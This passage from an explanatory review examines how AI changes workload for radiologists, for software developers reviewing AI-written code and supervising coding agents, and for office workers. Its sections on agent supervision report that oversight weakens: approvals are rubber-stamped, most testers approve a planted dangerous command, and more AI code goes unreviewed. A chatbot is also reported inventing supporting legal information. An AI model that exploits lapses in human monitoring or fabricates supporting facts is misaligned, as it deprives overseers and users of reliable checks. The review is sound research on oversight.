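Someone still has to check that the scores remain accurate, and Lång and colleagues say that a programme would need a system for monitoring the software's performance. But a few people can do this by comparing scores with later diagnoses, without following each scan as it comes in.

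A radiologist reading alone loses a colleague's second look. The proportion of cases referred to consensus meetings was nearly the same with AI (3.8%) as without it (3.7%), although Lång and colleagues had worried that radiologists reading alone would be anxious and refer more.

Sorting scans by risk also makes cancers rarer in the scans that one person reads. In the 2023 report, radiologists found a cancer in one in 14 scans that scored 10, one in 212 that scored 8 or 9, and about one in 5,000 that scored 7 or below. Most of the trial's radiologists read at least 5,000 scans a year, so someone who read only the lowest group would find about one cancer a year. Research on vigilance suggests that people's attention may lapse when signals are this rare, although radiologists can pause and look again, unlike the students who watched for faulty parts.

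The researchers wanted the scores to influence radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a scan was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. The results are consistent with this, but Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could itself lead radiologists to rely too much on AI over time.

### Whether 44% fewer readings means 44% less work

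MASAI defined workload as the number of readings and consensus meetings. It did not record reading times or radiologists' ratings of their effort. Assuming that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, Lång and colleagues estimated that using AI saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work for the first 80,000 women.

At the same speed of about 50 readings an hour, the 48,444 readings saved in the whole trial would take about 969 hours. Spread over 16 radiologists and 20 months, that is a useful but modest saving of roughly three hours a month each, or six if AI had sorted every woman's scan instead of half of them.

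*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, also found that replacing one of the two readers with AI for every scan would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' overall workload. This would halve the number of readings, but each reading takes only 30 to 60 seconds, and radiologists at breast centres also examine women with symptoms.

#### The readings that remain may take longer

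*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) did measure reading times. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists still read every scan, but they could choose to use software that tagged scans as "normal" if it found nothing suspicious. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" prompted the radiologist to look again.

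The median reading took 16 seconds for scans tagged normal, 30 seconds for scans with no tag and 99 seconds for those in the safety-net group. The averages were 39 seconds for scans tagged normal and 67 seconds for the rest. With the software, 59.4% of scans had the normal tag, so their share of the total reading time was:

(0.594 × 39) ÷ (0.594 × 39 + 0.406 × 67) = 46%

If nobody read these scans, the number of readings would fall by 59% but the total reading time by only 46%, and the average reading would lengthen from about 50 seconds to 67. In MASAI the two reductions were probably closer, because the AI removed the second reading of 92% of scans, including many that were not especially easy.

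The researchers could time readings only when radiologists used the software, so PRAIM does not show whether AI made reading faster. Radiologists may have read the tagged scans quickly because they were easy or because they trusted the tag.

Studies that compared reading times with and without AI have had different results. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study in Singapore, AI saved radiologists an average of 18 seconds on mammograms without cancer and 11 seconds on those with it. Judging by the averages, about half of the mammograms showed cancer, so the test was very unlike screening. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites another study in which reading took practically the same time with AI (149 seconds) as without it (146 seconds).

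#### Recalls and disagreements with the AI

Counting readings also leaves out the work that follows them. *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence* notes that each recalled woman creates a lot of work for the clinic. MASAI's AI group had 83 more recalls than the double-reading group. But to cancel out the 969 hours saved, each extra recall would have had to take nearly 12 hours of a radiologist's time, or almost five if a reading takes only 30 seconds. So the radiologists' total hours almost certainly fell.

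Effort is harder to judge, because radiologists' effort may have changed by more or less than the number of readings, just as scribe users reported more relief than their time logs could explain. Radiologists now also have to decide whether to believe the AI. In MASAI they recalled only 38.9% of the women whose scans the AI had put in the extra-high-risk group, so they overruled it about 400 times. In PRAIM they rejected just over half of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw, and the alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

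Overruling the AI may be stressful as well as slow. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, cite evidence that people hold radiologists more responsible for missing an abnormality if the AI had detected it. Some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagree with the software, which takes time. Parikh and Lexa also think that normal scans remind radiologists what normal anatomy looks like, and that reading only complex cases all day could be stressful.

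Before each reading session in MASAI, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read. A short questionnaire after each session would therefore have allowed a randomised comparison of how tiring the two kinds of session were.

### The burnout survey in China

The largest study of how radiologists feel about working with AI is less encouraging. In *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (2024), Liu, Ding and colleagues surveyed 6,726 radiologists, 89% of those invited, across mainland China between May and October 2023. They compared the 3,017 who regularly or consistently used AI to interpret images with the 3,709 who seldom or never did. Radiologists counted as burnt out if they scored high on emotional exhaustion or on depersonalisation, which means feeling detached from their patients.

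Burnout affected 42.9% of AI users and 37.3% of the others. After the researchers weighted the two groups to make them more alike, the figures were 40.9% and 38.6%. These weighted percentages alone give an odds ratio of about 1.10. The researchers report 1.20 (95% interval 1.10 to 1.30), from a model with further adjustments. This means that the odds of burnout, the number of people with it divided by the number without it, were 20% higher among AI users, not that burnout was 20% more common. The association is small by either measure. It was stronger among those who used AI consistently (odds ratio 1.39) than among those who used it regularly (1.17).

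The survey questioned everyone only once, so it cannot show whether the AI use or the burnout came first. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have exhausted radiologists, or that those who were already exhausted may have turned to it for help. Heavy workloads could also cause both, if hospitals with too many scans are more likely to buy AI. AI users read more images a day (a median of 131 compared with 100) and worked longer weeks (45 hours compared with 40). Weighting reduced these differences but did not remove them, and it cannot correct for anything the survey did not measure, such as the quality of a department's management.

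The link between more frequent AI use and more burnout does not show that AI causes burnout either, since the most overworked radiologists might use AI the most. To show cause, researchers would have to introduce AI to some radiologists at random, or at least follow the same radiologists from before they started using it.

Parikh and Lexa describe a second Chinese survey, by Fang and colleagues, in which radiologists who had used AI for longer had less burnout. That survey has the same weakness, because radiologists who were exhausted by AI may have stopped using it. Parikh and Lexa judge the evidence inconclusive.

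The survey also provides little evidence about sorting scans in breast screening. More than half of the radiologists worked mainly with CT scans, and Liu and colleagues asked only how often they used AI, not whether it reduced the number of cases they had to read. If radiologists still read every scan and must also consider the AI's marks, AI adds work unless it makes reading faster. Parikh and Lexa cite a review of AI in medical imaging. About two-thirds of the studies in the review that measured time found a saving, but a meta-analysis of the comparable ones found no overall effect. More than half of the studies in the review had declared or potential conflicts of interest.

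### Designs that remove more readings

Whether AI saves readings depends on how a programme uses it. The table shows how many people read each scan, leaving out consensus meetings:

| Design | Low-risk scan | High-risk scan |
|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | 2 | 2 |
| PRAIM (Germany) | 2 | 2 |
| MASAI (Sweden) | 1 | 2 |
| AI as the second reader | 1 | 1 |
| AI support for a single reader (South Korea) | 1 | 1 |
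| No human reading of scans tagged normal | 0 | 2 |

South Korea's programme used one reader for each scan, so AI could not remove a second reading. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI support there raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women. This increase is a good reason to use AI, but radiologists still read the same number of scans and also have to consider the AI's marks.

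The same review describes ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier trial in which one radiologist and AI together found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, describes a much larger test of this design, with 700,000 women at 30 sites in the United Kingdom. Denmark's screening programme already uses AI, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that reading workload there fell by 33.5%, with more cancers found and fewer false positives.

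Programmes may use the saving to screen more women. MASAI's double-reading group needed 2.07 readings per woman and its AI group 1.15, so the same number of readings would cover about 80% more women with AI. Eisemann and colleagues expect demand to grow because recent guidelines extend screening to younger and older women. Jessie Gommers, lead author of the final MASAI analysis, said in a statement quoted in AJMC's *Change is Coming* that AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. Either use would benefit patients, but radiologists might be as busy as before.

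The most radical design leaves the lowest-risk scans to AI alone. Eisemann and colleagues used their data to estimate what would have happened if nobody had read the scans the AI tagged normal. Screening would still have found 16.7% more cancers than in the group without AI, compared with 17.6% more when radiologists read every scan, and recalls would have been 15% lower. This estimate does not come from a trial. Radiologists chose for themselves when to use the AI, and the authors' affiliations include Vara, the company that makes it.

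If radiologists did not read the scans that the AI tagged normal, they would miss the cancers they now find despite the tag. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women whose scans had this tag, and 20 of them had cancer. Leaving those scans unread would therefore have spared about 94 women a needless recall for each cancer missed. Whether that is acceptable is for screening programmes and the women they invite to decide, and radiologists' workload is only one consideration.

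The scans left for radiologists would be harder on average, but radiologists would find a cancer in about one in 64 of them instead of one in 155, which might make it easier to stay alert. Nobody has measured whether the added difficulty or the higher cancer rate would matter more.

The Norwegian researchers consider replacing one of the two readers the largest reduction possible under current European guidelines and the EU's AI Act, which, as they understand it, requires people to oversee AI decisions in health care. They add that regulators still need to define this oversight, and that the definition might eventually allow AI to read low-risk mammograms alone.

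## Software developers who review AI-written code and supervise agents

AI gives people more to read in software development, unlike in breast screening, where it gives radiologists fewer scans to read. Developers use it to write code, and someone has to decide whether each change to a program is safe to use. The workload depends on the number of changes and on how much time and effort each one takes to review.

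Researchers have detailed records of how many changes developers make and some measurements of how long the changes take, but very little data on effort. Developers can therefore produce more, or finish sooner, without anyone knowing whether their job has become easier.

### From writing code to judging it

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete tools, which spread after GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022, suggest code as the developer types. The developer still decides what to write and accepts or ignores each suggestion. Since early 2025, developers have also used agents that take a written request, edit several files, run tests and revise their own work while the developer watches and approves changes. The newest agents work alone, often on a remote computer, and notify the developer when they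 finish.

An agent of this last kind usually hands back a pull request, a set of changes proposed for the main version of a program. A developer reads it, may ask for corrections, and then merges or rejects it. Many developers now both watch agents work, which is monitoring, and read their pull requests, which is output review. The person who gave the agent the task and a colleague may each check the AI-written code.

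Developers who write a change themselves know why each part is there. A reviewer sees only the changed lines and has to work out what the change is for, which other parts of the program rely on the old behaviour, and whether anything is missing, such as a test. Some of what a reviewer needs to know is not written down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) quotes a developer whose AI tool did not know that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of compatibility with older versions. A reviewer who also did not know this could easily approve a change that removed the line.

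A developer who gives an agent a task and comes back an hour later has not seen it choose between possible solutions, whereas a doctor who checks an AI scribe's note has at least heard the conversation it describes. The developer can ask the agent to explain its choices, but then has to judge the explanation as well.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

Becker, Rush and their colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which tests what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

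Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for that task. They allowed it for 136 tasks and ruled it out for 110. Developers could use any tool they liked, and mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The researchers calculated the effect of AI on time as:

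Change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. This figure adjusts for the developers' own predictions of how hard each task would be. Without the adjustment the difference was 34%, because the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder. Nobody had expected a slowdown:

| | Change in time with AI |
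|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Measured result | +19% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |

The developers' beliefs had hardly changed after dozens of hours of work. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so their error was specific to AI, not a general inability to judge time.

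To find out where the time went, the researchers labelled developers' activity in 84 hours of usable screen recordings, at intervals of about ten seconds. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. They were also idle for a slightly larger share of the time.

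On a task that took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, these shares would come to about 11 minutes of reviewing and 5 of waiting, so reviewing took substantial time but less than the 19 minutes added overall. Some of the reviewing led to no accepted code, since developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated in Cursor and often tested or edited code before rejecting it. Three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

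The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers already knew well. This fits the theory that automating what a skilled person does easily saves little effort, which Stapel and colleagues discussed for drivers. The result may therefore not apply to a new project or to code the developer has never seen.

#### Slower work may still have been easier

The trial measured time, but the developers did not rate their workload. Becker and colleagues considered whether developers were accepting slower work because it was easier, but had only scattered comments as evidence. One developer said working with AI felt like less effort, while another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests they found it useful in some way.

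The developers may have misjudged their time because the work felt easier, and the same might be true of the doctors who wrongly believed that an AI scribe had saved them time. Or the developers may have just remembered the occasions when AI worked well. Without ratings of effort, one cannot tell.

#### Why METR changed its design

These results describe tools from the first half of 2025, which newer agents have far surpassed. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's time.

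METR considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore left out many of the people and tasks for which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

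Developers often started an agent on one task and worked on something else while it ran, so they found it hard to say how long either task had taken. A task could take an hour from start to finish but need only ten minutes of a person's attention, and a developer with four such tasks might be very busy. Even accurate records of time per task are a poor guide to workload in that situation.

METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments with better pay, experiments with fixed tasks, and trials in which each developer works entirely with AI or entirely without it. It also plans to use questionnaires and studies of how developers spend their time, which could in principle measure effort.

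### More code than finished software

The METR trials compared the time people took on set tasks. Demirer and colleagues instead looked at how much developers produced. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where developers store code and work on it together. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows estimated output after developers had adopted autocomplete and both kinds of agent, compared with no AI:

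| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers think people are the bottleneck, because someone still has to review the code, fit it into the rest of the program and decide when it is ready. In their model, AI output that needs checking has no value until a person checks it.

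They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At that value, and if people put in no more effort than before, their model sets a limit on what unlimited code could achieve at the next stage:

Largest possible output = current output ÷ ∛(1 − θ)

Here θ is the percentage increase in a stage's output when the stage before it delivers 1% more. If θ were 0.5, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

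The 0.25 estimate comes from fitting the model to the fall-off between code and releases, so it cannot prove that review causes it. Some of the extra code may be longer than necessary or not worth releasing. Developers may also put more into each release, since the figures imply nearly twice as many pull requests per release as before.

Demirer and colleagues also did not measure how long people worked or how hard they found the work. If review is a bottleneck, reviewers could be exhausted, or they could be working at their usual pace while pull requests pile up.

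### What happened to reviewers at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

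Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of the increase might have happened without AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and estimated a more cautious 1.46 times. The company did not assign AI at random, so even this figure is uncertain.

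#### Review load and depth

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times. The researchers conclude that the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

Reviewers did not give all the extra pull requests the attention they had given before. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share checked by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total grew so much, it helps to convert the shares into numbers for every 100 pull requests in early 2025. The results are approximate:

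| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more pull requests than before, even though they reviewed a smaller share. With 1.5 times as many reviewers, the number of reviewed pull requests per reviewer rose by about 60%. It didn't double because so many pull requests now bypassed people. The number with comments rose by only about a tenth per reviewer. He and colleagues found the same pattern in individual records. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

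The logs record silent approvals but not the time spent reading, so it is hard to tell how much work each one involved. A reviewer may have read the change carefully and found nothing wrong, or glanced at it and trusted the AI reviewer. If most silent approvals were quick, reviewers' workload may have risen only slightly because they weren't checking the code as carefully as they were supposed to.

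The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines between early 2025 and April 2026, so counting pull requests understates how much code reviewers received. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that commits made with coding agents were larger than those made by people alone.

#### Time in review

After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than others by the same author in the same month. They attracted about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. The researchers think reviewers engaged with them more, which is plausible, but the 20% is a difference in elapsed time, which includes nights, meetings and time waiting in a queue, so it doesn't measure how much more effort reviewers spent.

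Pull requests that received thorough review did take longer to merge. Before volume rose sharply, the slowest tenth of pull requests with human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Times for pull requests as a whole recovered because the company let more of them skip thorough review, not because reviewers got faster.

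#### Quality and working hours

Lighter review did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the steady merge rate is weak evidence, because developers may have lowered their standard for merging. The other measures cover short periods and can miss defects that customers find later, or code that will be hard to maintain.

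The study collected no ratings of effort or fatigue, so its records of working time are the closest it comes to a measure of workload. By April 2026, developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and 11% of their activity took place outside their usual hours, up from 7%. These figures may exaggerate the change, because every additional pull request leaves another timestamp. Still, they give no sign that developers used the time AI saved to work less, which is unsurprising given that they had a target to double their output.

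#### Evidence from other organisations

The company had many new projects, no limits on AI spending and an explicit target, so its reviewers may have faced an unusually steep increase. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual output had risen by May 2026, but review time and bugs per developer had risen several times faster. Faros's figures do not show whether review took longer because reviewers worked more or because changes waited longer for a reviewer.

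*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI, a share that had barely changed since early 2024. The typical review rate for AI-written pull requests was 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap.

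That suggests a small number of very productive people account for much of the unreviewed AI code. The review rate fell below 30% for people who run fleets of agents. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so some of these people probably already worked in ways that involved less review.

### Approving each action or letting the agent run

A developer also has to decide how closely to supervise an agent before it produces a pull request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action, such as running a command, unless they changed the settings. Users can instead let it run and interrupt when they see something wrong.

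When users must approve an agent's commands, they know exactly when to look, but their other work is interrupted by many small decisions, most of them about harmless commands. Letting the agent run without approval removes the interruptions, but users must then notice problems for themselves, which is the part of monitoring that people in vigilance experiments found hard.

In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people use Claude Code. The Decoder reports that new users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions. This rose to over 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of around 9%, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

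Anthropic interprets the figures as showing that experienced users stop checking every action and step in only when needed. The figures fit this, and the increase in interruptions suggests that these users were still watching to some extent. But users who approve each action can reject a bad one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt, and a higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean closer attention. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those who trust the agent and like using it.

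Most of this supervision came in short spells. The median time Claude Code worked before stopping was 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand stretches of work lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026. Findings about people who watch a screen for an hour may therefore have applied to few users then, but could become more relevant as agents work for longer.

#### What approval rates can and cannot show

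Anthropic later made an automated check the default in place of most approvals. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change, so the company had an interest in showing that human approval worked badly. Users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work. Users may pay more attention to a plan because they have to decide what they want, while there is little to disagree with in a single command.

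Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This resembles the vigilance decrement, and it happened even though testers had to stop and answer each request, which they could do without reading it. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been people who clicked through quickly from the start, in which case the drop would overstate how much individual testers' attention declined.

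Neither the approval rates nor the interruption rates measure effort. Suppose two developers each receive 200 requests a day and approve 97% of them. One spends 3 seconds on each request, or 10 minutes a day, and the other spends 20 seconds, or more than an hour. The second does much more work and probably catches more mistakes. The first may still find the constant interruptions tiring, even though they take little time.

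Hours of use do not measure workload either. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but they could be concentrating the whole time or doing something else while it runs. To find out which, researchers would have to test developers' spare mental capacity while they supervise, or ask them about mental fatigue, as surveys of office workers have begun to do.

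## Office workers who oversee AI tools

Office workers in marketing, finance and human resources also check what AI produces, but they rarely leave the kind of records that software developers do. Most of the evidence on how tiring they find this checking comes from surveys and interviews as a result.

### Heavy oversight and mental fatigue

*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, March 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. The researchers, from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, use "AI brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Workers described a "buzzing" feeling, mental fog, headaches and slow decisions.

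Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced this kind of fatigue, which is at most about 208 of the 1,488 workers. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* puts the share at 26% in marketing, 19% in human resources and about 9% in management.

The main differences come from Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, and The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*:

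| Workers compared | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy or light oversight of AI | Mental effort | 14% higher with heavy oversight |
| | Mental fatigue | 12% higher |
| | Information overload | 19% higher |
| With or without "brain fry" | Decision fatigue | 33% higher with it |
| | Major errors | 39% more |
| | Intention to quit | 34% compared with 25% |
| AI replaces repetitive tasks, or does not | Burnout | 15% lower when it does |

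The percentages for effort and fatigue are hard to interpret because they depend on how researchers number the answers. A rise from 3.00 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 14%, but if the same answers are numbered from 0 to 4, the rise is from 2.00 to 2.42, or 21%. It is also unclear what kind of oversight tires people. Rogelberg's example is reading and interpreting generated text, which is output review, while ITPro describes people directly overseeing AI agents, which is closer to monitoring.

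The survey compared heavy with light oversight of AI. It didn't compare overseeing AI with doing the same job unaided, so the high effort and fatigue ratings don't show that oversight is harder than the work it replaces. The ratings are consistent with the stress that people report in laboratory vigilance tasks.

Each worker answered only once, so it is unclear whether brain fry made people want to quit or the reverse. The intention to quit was 25% among workers without brain fry and 34% among those with it, although The Decoder writes that it "rose" from one figure to the other. Workers who already disliked their jobs may have been more inclined to report both fatigue and a wish to leave. The nine-point difference is also imprecise because so few people reported brain fry. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 16 points.

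The researchers asked workers whether they had ever felt fatigue caused by excessive use or oversight of AI, so those who felt exhausted after a day at a screen had to decide whether AI was to blame. Because the question covered any past occurrence, one bad afternoon counted as much as a weekly problem. Workers also reported their own errors, and tired people may remember more of their mistakes.

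The Decoder points out that BCG advises companies on AI projects. The firm therefore has a commercial interest in finding a problem that managers can solve by redesigning work. BCG writes in its summary that using AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion, which is a reasonable hypothesis, but a one-time survey cannot establish it.

Workers who gave repetitive tasks to AI had lower burnout, which is consistent with the results on fatigue. Bedard and colleagues distinguish burnout, which involves physical and emotional distress, from the acute fatigue of overusing attention and memory. Someone in marketing might be glad to stop formatting monthly reports and still have a headache after checking 20 drafts. But the burnout result has the same weakness as the others, since workers with more control over their jobs may be less burnt out anyway and freer to choose what to hand over.

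### Whether checking takes more effort than producing

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) compares working with AI to working unaided more directly, by asking people about particular tasks. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 examples of using it. For each one, they rated whether six kinds of thinking had taken more or less effort than without AI.

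The table groups their answers, leaving out those who said an activity was not relevant to the task.

| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling information | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Organising and summarising ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking down a problem | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
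| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that effort moves from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting AI's answers into the work, and from doing a task to overseeing it. People's written explanations support this. In 111 responses, people said AI made information easier to find, and in 56 they said verifying it took more effort. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws said it tended to invent information that supported his argument, which took time to check. Another participant found that fitting AI-generated code into existing code took more effort than writing it from scratch.

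The ratings suggest a smaller change. AI helped least with evaluation, but even there people reported less effort about three and a half times as often as more effort. Total effort therefore seems to have fallen, with checking making up a larger share of it. However, the survey covered regular users, 72% of whom were under 35. People who found that checking AI took more effort than it saved may have stopped using it, so the survey would have missed them.

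Some of the relief may also come from checking less. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples, and were less likely to have done so when they had more confidence in AI's ability to do the task. The researchers estimated this with a logistic regression, in which a one-point increase in confidence multiplies the odds of thinking critically by:

Odds multiplier = e^coefficient

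Each extra point of confidence in AI, on a five-point scale, roughly halved the odds that someone thought critically about a task (coefficient −0.69). A 59% chance, for example, would fall to about 42%. Each extra point of confidence in one's own ability raised the odds by about 30% (coefficient 0.26). People with more self-confidence also found evaluating AI's work more effortful, perhaps because they examined it more closely.

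These associations do not show that confidence in AI makes people careless. People may be more confident in AI on simple tasks that need little checking, or less confident after finding mistakes. Lee and colleagues also noticed that participants sometimes confused putting in less effort overall with putting less effort into thinking critically, especially when they were happy with the result.

The researchers did not test anyone's abilities, although ITPro reports that the study found users' cognitive function had "atrophied". The word appears in the paper's introduction, where the researchers summarise Bainbridge's argument about what happens when people lose routine practice.

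### Where the saved time goes

Office workers could end the day just as tired even if AI makes most tasks easier, because they do more of them. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) examined this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* with a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, office clerks, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and working hours.

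Most AI chatbot users (85%) said they spent some of the saved time on other tasks. About 30% spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% took extra breaks or leisure. Users' recorded hours changed no differently from comparable non-users' hours after ChatGPT appeared, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models* (2025), put the average time saved at about 3%, or just over an hour in a 40-hour week.

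Chatbots also created work. The 2026 paper reports that about 8% of users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks because of the tools, compared with about 17% of users whose employers encouraged chatbot use, provided the tools or offered training. Roughly 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI's output for quality or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26% involved building AI into the way people worked.

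If each person had only one new task, about 6% of users at the more active workplaces would have had a new review task (0.17 × 0.35). Many more people probably check AI output, since someone who corrects a chatbot's email may not count this as a new task. Some of the extra work falls on people who save no time. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

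From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees and saw jobs expand. According to heise's *Study: AI does not make work easier, but more intense*, the company offered AI tools but did not require employees to use them.

In an interview with Laura Counts for the university, Ye says she watched people work, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* adds that the researchers were on site two days a week and spoke to people in engineering, product, design and operations.

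Employees took on work that would previously have gone to colleagues or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, filling what used to be pauses. They also did several tasks at once, such as running AI in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting. Often nobody had asked them to do more. Ye warns that this extra output can become the new standard and create pressure to produce even more.

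Workers described a sense of momentum and of being able to do more while they were prompting and experimenting with AI, but when they looked back on the whole experience, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. A workload questionnaire given after each task could therefore record relief every time, even if the day as a whole became more tiring.

The Berkeley findings may be compatible with the Danish records, which show no change in hours. Official records probably don't include work such as a prompt sent over lunch. The Danish estimate also allows for a change of up to 2%, or 48 minutes in a 40-hour week, so an extra nine minutes a day would fit within it. And the Danish data end in 2024, before the widespread use of AI agents, which some employees in the Berkeley study ran side by side.

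Ranganathan and Ye had the advantage of observing people at work instead of relying only on what those people remembered. But their study covers one company, and the published results are preliminary. It also had no similar group without AI for comparison, so it is hard to know how much of the extra work came from the technology and how much from the company's own ambitions.

### Checking, switching and higher targets

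Workers who oversee AI may be tired because checking is demanding, because they keep switching between tools, or because their employer expects more from them. A simple calculation shows why these causes are easy to confuse:

Daily oversight time = number of outputs × (checking time + switching time)

Suppose an office worker checks 20 AI outputs a day, spending 6 minutes on each and another 2 minutes getting back into the task after switching. That takes 160 minutes. The total rises to 240 minutes if checking takes 10 minutes instead of 6, if getting back into the task takes 6 minutes instead of 2, or if the daily target rises to 30 outputs. A survey question about AI-related fatigue alone could get the same answer in all three cases.

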